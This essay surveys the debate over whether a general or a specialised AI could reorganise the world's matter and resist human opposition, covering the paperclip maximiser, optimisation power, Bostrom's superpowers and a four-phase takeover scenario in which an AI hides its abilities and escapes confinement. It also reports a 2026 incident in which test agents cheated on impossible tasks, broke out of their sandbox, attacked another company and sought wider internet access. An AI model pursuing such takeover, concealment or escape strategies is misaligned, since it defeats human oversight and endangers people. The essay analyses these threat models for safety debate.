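# General and Specialised AI: What It Takes to Reorganise Matter and Resist Human Opposition

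## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program that can only play chess is a specialised, or narrow, system. A general system can do, or learn to do, most of the kinds of work that people do. The difference matters to a long-running argument about AI catastrophe, in which the best-known thought experiments feature a machine that reorganises the world's matter for its own purposes and defeats everyone who tries to stop it. Writers disagree about whether such a machine would have to be general, or whether a specialised system could do the same, alone, in a group, or after improving itself.

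A 2015 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, shows the disagreement clearly. In the comments under Richard Loosemore's essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, one commenter described a failing office-supplies company whose AI engineer, a gifted coder with little common sense, has until the end of the month to produce something. The engineer builds a self-improving program and tells it to maximise the number of paperclips the factory makes. The commenter thought the program would be stupid and would never be a general intelligence, yet would soon find out how to turn the world into paperclips. Another commenter replied that the program would have to be general, and far from stupid, to evade humanity's efforts to shut it down. Otherwise, somebody would simply pull out the power cord while the machine was busy with paperclip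 steel left as bait.

The two were arguing about slightly different things. The first was thinking about production, and at one point claimed only that a narrow machine could "cause problems". The second was imagining a contest with people, and a machine dangerous enough to threaten all of them. Someone else in the thread added that the machine would have to tell real paperclips from false signals on its own inputs, since a program that can fool its own counter could raise the count without making any paperclips.

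### The paperclip maximiser

The story behind this exchange dates from March 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, mentioned a machine intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the fuller version at a conference a few months later. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine's top goal becomes making paperclips. The machine turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal.

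Yudkowsky has since described the lesson differently. In his version, the designers aim for something sensible and nobody enters the wrong goal, but the machine's internal processes produce a goal that looks arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on a site for AI safety research, takes its new name from this version. The two versions differ on how the machine gets its goal, but both require the machine to perform the same feats afterwards.

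Neither version can show that the machine has to be general, because both assume it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He says superintelligences confined to one domain are "worth exploring" but sets them aside. The Alignment Forum page also describes the maximiser as an artificial general intelligence, but adds that if society comes to run largely on automated systems, the first "borderline" general AI might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick that doesn't require great general intelligence.

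The choice of paperclips hardly matters, because the story rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals favour the same intermediate aims. A machine that pursues paperclips can make more of them if it has more metal, energy and computing power, and will make fewer if someone switches it off or gives it another goal. The same reasoning applies if the goal is stamps or mathematical proofs. People matter to such a machine because they might interfere with it and because it could use them as raw material. Caplan (2016), an economist replying to Yudkowsky point by point, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of the idea: the maximiser need not hate anyone, but human bodies contain atoms that it could use, so it would make fewer paperclips if it left people alive.

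Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a mathematical variant in which a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself more computers. A system gains by seizing more resources only when the ones it already has aren't enough.

An incident from the summer of 2026 provides a real case to compare with the thesis. AI agents being tested at OpenAI were given tasks that happened to be impossible to complete honestly. While trying to cheat, they broke out of their test environment and attacked the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reviewed the agents' records in August. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, said afterwards that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access, often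 reasoning that it might be useful. Nothing in their instructions told them to do this. The agents ran on language models, which have very wide abilities, so the incident does not show what a specialised system would do.

A specialised system is probably less likely to act on instrumental convergence, because it would have to represent the fact that someone could switch it off and connect that fact with its goal. (A designer could also build in the protective behaviour directly, or a training process could reward it, but then the behaviour would not follow from the goal.) A chess engine shows a small-scale version of the pattern. It guards its queen in almost every game because a queen helps with nearly any plan, but it does nothing to guard its power supply, because it represents only the game.

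### Specialised and general systems

A domain here means a class of problems with its own kinds of states, actions and rules, such as Go, protein structure or running a company. To tell specialised systems from general ones, a participant in a 2013 LessWrong discussion suggested calling a system domain-specific if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. By this test, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is specialised, because no number of demonstrations will teach it to sort mail. An ordinary person can become a cook, a driver or a babysitter after some teaching, and sometimes just by watching.

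A specialised system performs well in one domain and cannot move to another until someone redesigns or retrains it. A general system can perform, or learn to perform, tasks across most domains in which people act, including ones its makers never planned for. Needing to learn a new task does not make a system specialised, since people have to learn too. A general system picks up the task itself from instruction or experience, in roughly its existing form. With a specialised system, outsiders have to build a new training set-up and often end up with a different system, as when engineers "teach" a narrow program a new game by training it again from scratch.

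Real systems fall at various points between these descriptions. Deep Blue is near the narrow end: its engineers wrote chess knowledge into it by hand and built special chips to search through positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned much of its skill from records of human games and from playing against itself, but it too could play only one game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one. The *Superintelligence FAQ* says that Go programs went from never winning a professional game to world-champion strength in six months. The programs became much better at Go in that time without gaining the ability to do anything else.

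AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is hard to classify as general or specialised. DeepMind gave one learning procedure the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it reached superhuman strength in each by playing against itself. But each game had its own separately trained network, and the chess network could not play Go. "AlphaZero" is therefore one fairly broad system if the name refers to the learning procedure, or three narrow ones if it refers to the networks.

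Present-day language-model agents go much further. Developers train one model on a very large amount of text and other data, then connect it to tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. The same model can write software, check a contract or plan a journey, and a user switches it to a new job by describing the job in words. Its abilities are uneven, and it cannot handle physical objects unless someone gives it control of a robot. It still counts as general, or close to it, by the 2013 test, whose author knew of no such machine at the time.

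A system that starts out specialised might become more general through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the AI that makes the next improvement, for instance by rewriting its own source code or designing better hardware. Whether this happens depends on which model of self-improvement is right.

### Measuring optimisation power

Counting domains says nothing about how well a system does in any of them. For that Yudkowsky proposed a measure, first in *Optimization* (2008) and then in more detail in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The idea is that a capable system steers events into a small target, and that the size of the target gives the size of the achievement. Take all the outcomes that could have come about and rank them by the system's own preferences. Count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

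**bits = log₂ (number of all outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)**

Yudkowsky measures optimisation power in bits. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A random choice would match or beat a twenty-bit outcome about once in a million tries.

A factory program, for example, might have to schedule ten jobs on one machine. The jobs can run in 3,628,800 different orders, and the program ranks these by how little time the machine spends on changeovers. It finds an order such that 3,543 orders, including that one, are at least as good, or about one in 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, the program has exerted 10 bits. If it had found the single best order, the figure would be nearly 22.

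Now suppose that the machine's operators threaten to strike over night shifts. The possible settlements range from ruinous for the factory to very favourable. The scheduler can't represent a grievance or make an offer, so it has no influence over which settlement is reached, and its optimisation power in the negotiation is zero. This is true even if the talks end well for the factory, because bits count towards a system's optimisation power only to the extent that the outcome depends on what the system did. The formula would give the scheduler a high score for a good settlement if it were applied without checking what caused the outcome.

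The measure has limits, most of which Yudkowsky acknowledged. Outside small formal problems nobody can list all the outcomes, so for most real cases the number is an ideal that nobody can compute. The measure also tracks how rare a good outcome is, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) illustrated this with two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones or all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code are enough. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds like a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although most people would call this task harder. Yudkowsky answered that the repetition task looks easy only because a human reader sees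 the short program at once, and that a system making random guesses, and told only "right" or "wrong", would find it harder than the music task. His answer seems correct as a defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that we can learn little about how capable a system is by comparing bits across unlike problems.

The raw measure also leaves out the resources a system uses. Given enough time, a program that tries every possibility will score as high as any other. Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense, because economists describe output as a function of many separate inputs, which a single division cannot capture. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "very naive" and that it might only be possible to rank some systems above others, without giving each a score.

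Yudkowsky combines these ideas to define intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*, meaning the ability to hit small targets in many different domains with few resources. This resembles the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence* uses both definitions to explain why Kasparov counts as more intelligent than Deep Blue despite losing to it, since he would have won at almost anything else. Some critics hold that Yudkowsky's definition confuses intelligence with power. Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization* that the label can be dropped when the question is about catastrophe. If a machine's outputs lead to everyone's death, it doesn't matter whether a philosopher would have called it intelligent, and a machine that can barely steer events will do little harm whatever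 it is called. It is therefore more useful to know how many bits of optimisation a system can exert, and in which domains.

### Two abilities

The paperclip maximiser needs optimisation power for at least two very different tasks. It has to reorganise matter on a vast scale, which means finding ore, refining it, generating power, making parts and building factories that make more factories. It also has to withstand opposition, which means carrying on while people try to stop it. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be capable of both. He expects it to develop molecular manufacturing (building objects by controlling individual molecules) and self-reproducing space probes. He also expects it to develop weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and thinks that if it were held on an isolated computer, it might persuade its keepers to let it out.

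Reorganising matter and resisting human opposition are different kinds of problem. Refining ore may be difficult, but the ore's chemistry does not change in response to being mined, so engineers can work out much of the process in advance. Human opponents change what they do in response to the machine, and they can choose where to attack it. They might cut the electricity, freeze a bank account, get a court order or bomb the site, and a defence against one of these may be useless against the next.

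A system could therefore be good at reorganising matter but unable to resist human opposition, or the reverse. Algae can cover a lake by turning dissolved nutrients into copies of themselves, with no intelligence, but they can't stop an engineer from cutting off the phosphorus. A highly automated mine and steelworks could process huge amounts of rock and still stop when somebody opened a circuit breaker. By contrast, a computer worm may survive years of attempts to delete it, and a persuasive chatbot might talk its owners out of shutting it down, though neither could make even a simple physical object.

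How much resistance a machine must withstand also depends on the people around it. If the paperclip factory earns money, its owners will hire guards and lawyers for it, and for a time the machine may not need any ability to handle conflict itself. A single machine does not need both abilities, since one specialised system could run factories while another handles security.

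## The view that only a general system could do both

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect any machine able to reorganise the world's matter and resist human opposition to be a general one. So do Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Rob Bensinger, who has answered critics on MIRI's behalf. None of the four has shown that a specialised system could never do both, and Bensinger suspects that in principle one might manage tasks of comparable difficulty. But they think the work involves so many kinds of problem that anyone who builds a machine for it will almost certainly have built a general reasoner.

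The most direct argument is in Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He uses "general intelligence" for whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and the mathematics of category theory, although evolution selected for neither. His argument concerns "STEM-level" machines, which can reason about science, technology, engineering and mathematics at least as well as people do. This is a higher bar than handling tasks in most domains. He allows that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, might already be general by looser definitions.

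### Board positions and states of the world

A reasoner's hypothesis space is the set of possibilities it can consider. AlphaGo's contains only sequences of Go positions. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements. None of them represents anything outside the game, so AlphaGo, like a chess engine, cannot plan to protect its electricity supply.

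A machine that mines ore or evades the police has to reason about the physical world, and Bensinger argues that this involves problems different in kind from those AlphaGo solves. A program can hold a complete Go position in memory, but no computer can simulate a steelworks atom by atom. The machine therefore needs models at several levels of detail and has to choose between them. It might need chemistry to predict when a furnace lining will fail, and some idea of human motives to predict whether the train drivers will strike. It also has to use most of its computing power on the few questions that matter at the moment. AlphaGo can use shortcuts that work only in Go to select which moves to ignore. Problems in the physical world vary so much that, in Bensinger's view, the shortcuts have to be general.

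This argument explains why AlphaGo is harmless, but it is less conclusive about other specialised systems, many of which already reason about some part of the physical world. Software that represented only rock, machinery and electric power could run an automated mine very well, but opponents could disrupt the mine by interfering with something the designers had left out, such as its supply of spare parts. So the case for needing a general system is stronger for resisting people than for reorganising matter.

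### All the sciences at once

Bensinger also argues from human evolution. Physics and organic chemistry are far too recent for natural selection to have favoured skill at them, yet the human brain can do both. He infers that the sciences draw on the same basic mental machinery, so a system that has it for one science has it for the rest. The system would still have to learn each subject, and it might be bad at physics, as many clever people are, because it had not studied it.

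He adds that having all the sciences is worth much more than the sum of what each would bring. One insight can lead to dozens of others in different fields, and someone who knows several fields can found new ones. The designers of a computer chip factory, for example, need both optics and chemistry to know how a change in the light source will affect the chemical coating on the chip. Ten sciences form 45 such pairs, and ten specialised systems would cover none of them unless something connected the systems. Human specialists connect their fields by talking to one another, which they can do because each is also a general reasoner.

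Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion from how AI systems are trained. Specialised systems usually become skilled through huge numbers of attempts, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. In his list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, which MIRI publishes, he points out that nobody could make a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology (machinery with parts the size of molecules). A machine that succeeded would have to learn on problems it could practise, then apply that learning to a task far outside its training. He says an attack on the world's computer chips would be just as hard to practise, "because people will notice". Yudkowsky was discussing machines that people might use to stop others from building dangerous AI, but a machine acting against people would face the same difficulty.

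He also thinks that abilities are hard to confine. His example is that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving red cars works for blue cars too. This gives little support to the wider claim, because a car's colour has no bearing on how to drive it, and the skill of driving cars of any kind may still be useless in a negotiation.

### Why Bensinger expects general systems first

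Bensinger expects people to automate two tasks only once they have STEM-level AI, if ever: performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, untidy operating theatre, and matching a smart human scientist across all the work of one hard science. He suspects that somebody could in principle build a narrow system for either task, without the machinery for reasoning about all the sciences. But he "very strongly" expects people to find general reasoners that can do these things before they work out how to build narrow ones. He again cites evolution, which produced general intelligence without foresight when humans had hardly any technology. This suggests that general reasoners may be fairly easy to find.

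With this concession, the claim that only a general system could do both becomes a forecast about what engineers will build first. The evolutionary evidence for that forecast is thin, because it comes from a single species and evolution had already produced many specialised abilities, such as echolocation in bats. Evolution could hardly have produced a narrow organ for astrophysics, because no ancestor would have benefited from one, but engineers can aim at a narrow target whenever somebody pays them to. The success of language models is better evidence for Bensinger, since their developers got programming, translation and mathematics out of one system instead of building a separate one for each.

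He does not expect a general system to stay at the human level for long. People can barely multiply two large numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory. Developers use far more computing power to train a system than to run it, so the hardware that trained one system could then run many copies.

### The argument from plans

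Bensinger thinks the danger from AI lies in plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world into a state that is hard to reach. He thinks an AI could threaten people without being self-aware or an "agent" in some special sense, contrary to what many people suppose.

In Bensinger's thought experiment, you pick a plan at random from all those that anyone could write in some formal language, weighted by length. You know only that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software). He thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

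He reasons that a task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things. He also applies instrumental convergence to the plans themselves, arguing that most successful plans will include steps for gathering resources and removing threats, whatever the planner's motives. People count as resources, and also as threats because they might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan. He accepts that some successful plans would be harmless, but thinks they are a tiny minority.

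A commenter objected that a hunter-gatherer might have reasoned the same way about airlines or microchips, concluding that nobody could organise so much research and labour without enslaving large parts of society. People did organise it, and living standards rose. Bensinger replied that humans are safe in this respect because they have human values, so their record is little evidence about plans from other sources. He admits that a random draw is a poor model of present-day AI, and claims only that AI plans will resemble random successful plans more than they resemble the plans of brilliant humans. The thought experiment depends heavily on this claim, but language models learn from human writing, so their plans may be much more human than a random draw would be. Bensinger doubts this, because a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds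 without being like a cloud.

The argument from plans supports a need for generality only when combined with the earlier point about hypothesis spaces. On its own, it seems to make generality irrelevant, because a plan that kills people would do so whether a general or a specialised system wrote it. But the plan would have to include steps in many domains, from laboratory research to dealing with governments, and the system that found it must have been able to tell good steps from bad ones in all of them. People would also react while the plan was under way, so it would need either instructions for a vast number of possible reactions or a system that could work out new steps as it went along.

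### Six superpowers and a takeover

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six skills that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world and calls them cognitive superpowers. A system has a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined skill of the rest of civilisation, so two systems can't have the same one at the same time. *Superintelligence 8*, a LessWrong reading group's guide to the chapter on these superpowers, summarises what each is for. The table also separates uses in reorganising matter from uses in resisting people, a division Bostrom doesn't make.

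| Superpower | Reorganising matter | Resisting people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Indirect: improves the machine's other skills | Indirect: improves the machine's other skills |
| Strategising | Planning long projects | Overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting human workers | Escaping control and winning support |
| Hacking | Taking over computers and infrastructure | Escaping confinement and seizing military robots |
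| Technology research | Designing factories and spacecraft | Designing weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Buying materials and equipment | Buying influence and protection |

Technology research contributes most to reorganising matter. It could also supply weapons, but these would not help a machine whose owners switched it off before it had built any. To avoid being switched off that early, the machine would depend mainly on strategising, social manipulation and hacking.

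Bostrom says that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers. He is unsure whether a system limited to one domain could have some of them for long without acquiring the others, partly because it might use one to gain the rest. Building a machine with even one superpower seems to him as hard as building general AI. He can imagine a specialised engineering system that designs molecular machines and has no other skills, but he thinks it might need a wide range of abilities to understand its users' requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain the materials for its designs.

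His illustrative takeover has four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, at first with a great deal of help.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, improves rapidly and acquires all six superpowers.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and pretends to be cooperative. It talks or hacks its way out of any confinement. It then collects money and computing power.
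4. **Overt implementation.** The AI no longer needs secrecy. It might begin by killing people and destroying any automatic systems that could oppose it. If it were sure that nobody could interfere, it might simply start building, and people would die as solar panels, reactors and other installations covered the land.

Large-scale construction comes only in the last phase, but the machine has to deal with people much earlier, while it still depends on their computers and electricity. A system that excelled at building factories but knew nothing about people would fail during covert preparation, unless its owners wanted the factories and it had nothing to hide.

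Bostrom also retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins, orders the DNA for them from a laboratory and gets someone to mix the results. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom thinks only the molecular design needs superhuman ability. A human could find a gullible person on the internet, and a human has already thought up the plan. A machine following this route would therefore need superhuman ability in one field and competence in several others.

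Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky says he hears this less often since Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. But AlphaFold 2 is a specialised system, so a narrow program has already done part of the work that the scenario gives to a superintelligence. Designing proteins that assemble into a working factory is much harder than predicting how proteins fold.

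### Davis's objection

Bostrom attributes human dominance to brains with only slightly more abilities than those of other animals. He says this small difference led to cities, spacecraft and hydrogen bombs, so a much greater intelligence would probably be extremely powerful.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questions this inference in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He points out that brain size and complexity increased much more before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not dominate them. Davis also objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity and assumes that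 enough of it would defeat the united efforts of eight billion people. He says a faster machine only saves time, because a slower one could eventually do the same things.

Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom's argument depends on neither omnipotence nor a single scale of intelligence. He argued that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power, and that an AI could improve at programming, and through that at many other separate skills, without having a single overall score for intelligence.

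Bensinger replied to the point about the elephant that the differences Bostrom describes are far larger than those between mammals. Computer hardware could in principle run at least a million times faster than the brain. At that speed, a group of AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day, which would be a large advantage in a contest. He conceded that some discoveries might have to wait for slow physical work, such as building a huge particle accelerator, which would also make the AI easier for people to monitor.

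His reply shows that the elephant is a poor guide to what a much faster mind could do. But it does not refute Davis's main point, because the million-fold figure describes what hardware could do and is not evidence of how such a mind would fare against opponents. The rise of humans happened once, and nobody can tell from one case how much power the next increase in intelligence would bring.

Davis returned to the subject in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), where he said that Neolithic villagers could still kill a genius sent to them from 2019. Bensinger had earlier thought that a person sent back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably become dominant. The two travellers differ mainly in their equipment. A newly built AI would be more like Davis's traveller because it would own no weapons or factories, although, unlike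 that traveller, it could run in many places at once. Davis also said that cheap machines able to copy themselves would be dangerous even with very little intelligence, as rabbits were in Australia.

The reading-group guide also raises the possibility that humans may owe their dominance less to general intelligence than to better ways of storing information and passing it on. One participant thought that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Even if culture explains most of the difference, a machine would have to understand writing on a great many subjects to make use of human knowledge, so it would need to be fairly general.

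### How intelligent the machine would have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that if people rush to create smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and humanity dies out in the process.

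Yudkowsky and Soares think such a machine would have to be general, but could be less intelligent than Bostrom requires. Another part of the supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), defines superhuman AI as AI that has the "spark of generality" separating humans from chimpanzees and is better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems. A superintelligence would go much further and outdo whole groups of people in every domain of practical importance. Yudkowsky and Soares consider superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

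They distinguish generality from the number of tasks a system can do. In mid-2025 they guessed that GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child, although it knew far more. GPT-5 might have memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, while a child managed similar tasks through deeper understanding. If so, a system could do many tasks and still fail when an opponent did something unfamiliar.

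The book tells a fictional story about a machine of this more modest kind. In it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity. It could copy itself almost at once, whereas a human takes about twenty years to grow up, and the copies would work around the clock towards the same goal. It could pay or blackmail people to act for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, which asked its audience for money to hire a server and eventually held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

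They compare their prediction to one about Stockfish, a leading chess program. People can predict that Stockfish will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people trust Stockfish on the basis of a long record of games, played under fixed rules from equal starting positions. There is no such record for a conflict between an AI and humanity, and the AI would begin with far fewer physical resources. Stockfish is also a specialised system, so its victories are not evidence that general systems win conflicts.

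### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) turns a version of this view into a policy proposal. He describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (broad scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A chess program is highly intelligent in this sense but has very little generality, while a chatbot that needs constant supervision has generality without much autonomy. Aguirre thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines with the same combination could replace them.

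He therefore wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine all three properties at a high level. Developers of systems that do combine them would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of more limited systems would face lighter regulation and have some protection from this liability. Aguirre also proposes hard limits on how much computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI.

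Aguirre and Bensinger disagree about autonomy. Aguirre thinks a system is dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, so removing autonomy should make it much safer even if it keeps the other two. Bensinger thinks the plans themselves are dangerous. A system that only printed plans for people to carry out would have little autonomy, and its developer could qualify for lighter treatment under Aguirre's liability rules. If Bensinger is right, carrying out one of its more ambitious plans could still kill everyone. Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight. A regulator would then have to judge the combined system, because tools that are each safely narrow could together have all three properties.

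## The view that specialised systems could be enough

Aguirre worries that tools that are safe separately could be dangerous together. This is one of several reasons to doubt that a catastrophe requires a general machine, and some of the people who doubt it disagree about almost everything else. One argument is that a single system could be so good at one skill that it could obtain the others it needs through money, hired people or institutions. Another is that many specialised systems could do together what none could do alone. A third is that specialised systems could wear down a society's defences without opposing anyone. These arguments differ greatly in how able the machine itself must be to resist people.

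### One decisive skill

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) considers an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world. The usual argument instead holds that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, calls the abilities needed for a takeover "crucial capabilities". He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and says there are doubtless others. On his argument, an AI would only have to exceed people in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for a takeover. This also answers critics who say that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody need fear an AI that exceeds people in all of them.

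How strong a crucial capability must be depends on how well others can defend against it. A skill at biological attack that would be catastrophic in one world might be a minor threat in another with better defences. Sotala adds that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. This example supports the view that specialised systems could be enough, because people can put a narrow system in a powerful position.

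The AI in Sotala's summary is still a general one, though he calls it "dumb" compared with a superintelligence. But *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the full chapter, says in its abstract that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

Sotala also sets a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely, while Sotala's "major strategic advantage" means enough to pose a risk of a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI that destroyed most of civilisation, and itself in the process, would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

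The decisive-skill argument is appealing largely because of this lower threshold. A system that does its damage in one attack doesn't need to survive the response, whereas the paperclip maximiser has to keep working for as long as anyone might stop it. Sotala thinks a contained catastrophe could still lead to a worse one by disrupting institutions and long-term planning and leaving people less able to handle the next AI that got out of control.

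In one of his scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build prototypes with harmful goals and modest abilities. Each AI reasons that a stronger rival may soon appear, so it attacks early despite poor odds, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. These AIs may be good at only one thing, but they can compare themselves with rivals and estimate their chances of success, which no chess engine can do.

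In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith says that specialised systems can be very dangerous. One that was highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one skilled at persuasion could turn an election. But he assumes that all of these systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that the model is broad enough to answer questions such as what would happen if people tried to switch them off. He calls having such a broad model strategic awareness, and says that AlphaGo lacks it.

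Carlsmith's specialists therefore have narrow skills but broad understanding. Such a system might be useless at most jobs, but it would have the wide hypothesis space that Bensinger thinks a machine needs to deal with the physical world. A system whose understanding was also narrow might do great harm if someone directed it at a target, but it could not foresee that people would try to stop it.

### Borrowed skills and captured institutions

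In the LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, participants discussed how a system with one cognitive superpower might acquire the others. A supremely persuasive system could get AI researchers to improve it. A system that excelled at making money or hacking could pay for the same research if it were also about as persuasive as a person. An inventive system could become rich if it understood the economy. Most of these routes require a second skill. A specialised system may lack that skill, even though it seems modest because most adults have it.

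If a specialised trading program predicted share prices better than anyone else, its fund would become enormously rich and could buy factories, computers and lobbyists. But the program represents only prices and orders, so it could not try to change the law, and the fund's owners would decide what to buy.

One participant thought that a narrow system might be hard to stop if it planned wars or traded shares inside an accepted institution, such as an army or a hedge fund, because outsiders may see no grounds to intervene until it is too late. This seems the most convincing explanation of how a narrow system could make up for the abilities it lacks, since the institution already employs lawyers, guards and buyers. Those employees, rather than the system itself, would then be the ones resisting human opposition.

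Sotala lists several reasons why people might voluntarily free an AI or give it power. They might want to keep up with competitors, commit a crime, act on an ethical conviction, or save themselves from a desperate situation such as approaching death, or they might be confident that the AI is safe. An AI could even control a company in practice while formally confined, if its advice had never been wrong and no employee would risk their job by going against it.

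His example is a strategic adviser at Google. The company follows the adviser's recommendations, becomes more powerful and starts taking questionable actions, but by then society can't stop it. Meanwhile, code written by the adviser secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. A system that knew only business strategy might manage everything except the sabotage, since Google's own staff would deal with regulators and critics. To carry out the sabotage, it would also need to recognise its rivals, write software and hide what the software did.

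Automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation a system needs. If software opens the valves and signs the orders, hacking may be enough to control them, whereas a hacker would also have to deceive any people who did those jobs. This is probably the best reason to take seriously the suggestion on the Alignment Forum that a fairly narrow trick might be enough to take over a highly automated society. Carlsmith similarly notes that AI systems seeking power might be better able to use automated infrastructure than infrastructure that depends on people.

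Such an automated society would probably contain general systems too. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that as narrow AI takes over the work that suits it, more of the remaining bottlenecks are in work that needs flexibility, which increases the reward for building general AI. A specialised system would then have to succeed against defenders who might have general AI.

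Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that a takeover would be a sensible plan for any AI. In his conference talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he observed that taking over the world includes overthrowing the government of China. The AI would presumably have to succeed the first time, without knowing what surveillance or AI the Chinese government had. He expects people to acquire broad strategic understanding before AI systems do, including how to avoid attention from intelligence agencies. Avoiding that attention would be very hard for a system to learn by trial and error.

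Drexler therefore worries more about people using powerful AI than about AI acting on its own. *Narrow AI Nanny* explores how people could use narrow AI for a supposedly protective purpose. They would gain a decisive strategic advantage and then control the world well enough to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence. These operators could supply the aim and the political judgement, so the AI would need neither.

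How much the machine itself must resist depends on which skill it has. A self-copying hacking program could hold out on its own, as computer worms do, but only on computer networks. A system that trades, invents or advises businesses would rely on its owners, and would be safe only as long as they found it useful.

### AI services

Drexler, whose main proposal is about what specialised systems can do in combination, describes present-day AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* compares these services with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a separate car, crane and gun. Similarly, one service might surpass every human at translation and another at running election campaigns, but the campaign service could not design a rocket.

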